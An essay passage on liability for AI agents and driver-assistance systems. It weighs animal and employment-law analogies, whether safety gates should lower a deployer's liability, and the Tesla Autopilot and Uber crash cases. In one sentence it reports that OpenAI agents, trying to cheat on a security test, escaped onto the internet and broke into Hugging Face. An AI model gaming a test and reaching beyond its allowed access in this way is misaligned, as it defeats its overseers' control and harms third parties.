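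A gate should not transfer liability away from the company that deploys the database agent. The agent is like a pit bull, since it can do serious damage and has a known owner, and the gate is like a muzzle. A muzzle makes the dog less dangerous and might justify lighter regulation, but the dog still belongs to its owner.

The comparison helps less when several people share control. A dog usually has one owner, whereas an agent has a developer, a deployer, a rule author and perhaps an approver. Someone would still have to decide which of them counts as the owner, which is often what the parties dispute.

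It can also be too easy to call an AI system a wolf. Farrar's example of agents beyond control comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, surprised the people running it by reaching the internet and breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But those agents had a known owner, and a person whose dog escapes still owns the dog. If losing control of a pit bull could turn it into a wolf, a company might owe less the more badly it lost control. The category better suits systems whose owner has died or cannot be found.

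Schneier would use employment and agency law instead of animal law, treating an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. If a company is liable for mistakes in summaries written by its employees, it should also be liable when an AI writes them. Otherwise, he argues, companies would have a reason to replace employees with AI to avoid liability. The liable party is easier to identify under this proposal than under the animal comparison, but if a gate maker or developer was more at fault, the deployer is left to recover its losses from them.

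### Should a good gate lower liability?

The dispute over the Tesla verdict is partly about whether safety features should count against the company that adds them. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, the business federation and its allies argue that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety technology without offering more. They predict that manufacturers will respond by leaving such technologies out.

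They also argue that the three missing safeguards were not standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. Braking for hazards outside the lane might have caused new accidents, because a car that stops for an imaginary obstacle may be hit from behind. Uber gave a similar reason for its one-second wait. Florida law requires courts to judge a design by the knowledge available when the company made the product.

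These points are fair about braking but less persuasive about the limit on where Autopilot would work. Tesla had already told drivers which roads were unsuitable, so it did not need hindsight to identify the danger. Autopilot also takes over part of the driving, so it is not simply a safety feature like a seat belt. One of the victims' experts argued that handing over part of the driving had made McGee complacent. A company should not owe more for adding a gate to an agent it was going to run anyway, but it may well owe more for having added the agent.

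A gate can lower a deployer's liability in different ways, depending on the liability rule. Suppose an agent without a gate would cost customers £100,000 a year on average, and a gate would cost £20,000 a year and reduce these losses to £10,000. If the deployer is liable only for negligence, and a court would consider it negligent to have no gate, the deployer can pay £20,000 for the gate and owe nothing more, while customers bear the remaining £10,000. If the deployer is liable regardless of fault, it pays £30,000 with the gate and £100,000 without it.

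The deployer has a good reason to install the gate under either rule, because a gate that works saves it money by preventing harm. The deployer therefore does not need a legal discount as a reward. The choice of rule determines who pays for the accidents that a careful company cannot prevent.

The liability rule also affects how much the company uses the agent. If it runs the gated agent ten times as often, the remaining losses rise to about £100,000 a year. A deployer that has to pay for those losses will weigh them against the value of the extra work. A deployer that is liable only for negligence can leave its customers to bear them, unless a court decides that running the agent so often was itself careless. Courts may find that difficult to judge.

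This is a strong argument for making deployers liable without fault when their agents can do serious damage. The main argument against it is that such a rule might discourage useful products, especially if juries can add large and unpredictable punitive damages. But a legislature could require deployers to cover the losses in every case and punish only those that were seriously at fault. A company with a good gate would then still have to pay compensation, but it would not be punished.

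Some lawmakers would rather limit liability. A Florida bill would have protected makers of advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it, according to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site.

The standard of care will probably rise. According to PYMNTS, Frankfurt Kurnit warns that precautions that seem adequate now may count as negligent once the industry has settled on firmer standards. If most deployers come to block deletions by default, a court may be less forgiving of one that does not. It would be fair to apply that stricter standard to agents that companies run after the practice becomes common, but not to a 2024 gate that lacked a feature nobody had thought of.

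### Liability without blame, and blame without liability

Legal liability and moral responsibility differ most clearly when someone must pay for an accident that was nobody's fault. A company often has to compensate the victim when a careful employee makes a mistake. We can think this is fair because the company profits from the work and can insure against the risk, and still not blame the company. The same may be true of a manufacturer that is liable for an undetected defect.

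Someone can also be morally at fault without being convicted of a crime. No court convicted anyone at Uber for the decisions that left Vasquez as the main safeguard, although several of those decisions were careless. Criminal courts rightly require stronger proof than we need for an ordinary moral judgement, because they can send people to prison. They also tend to deal more easily with one person's mistake on one night than with many small decisions over a year.

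Courts sometimes exclude relevant evidence. In American federal courts, plaintiffs generally cannot use a company's later repairs to prove that it was negligent, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. Victims who sue for damages cannot use the NTSB's accident reports as evidence either. Someone deciding whether Uber or Amazon was to blame has no reason to follow these rules. Within nine months, Uber found a way to keep Volvo's braking on, which is good evidence that it could have done so earlier.

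A settlement may compensate a family without requiring anyone to explain why the brakes were off. If Kiener is right that people are owed an answer even when nobody was at fault, a company that pays and says nothing has met its legal obligation but still owes the family an answer. Tesla, by contrast, had to explain its design to a jury. On Kiener's view, it would owe Benavides's family that explanation even if it won its appeal.
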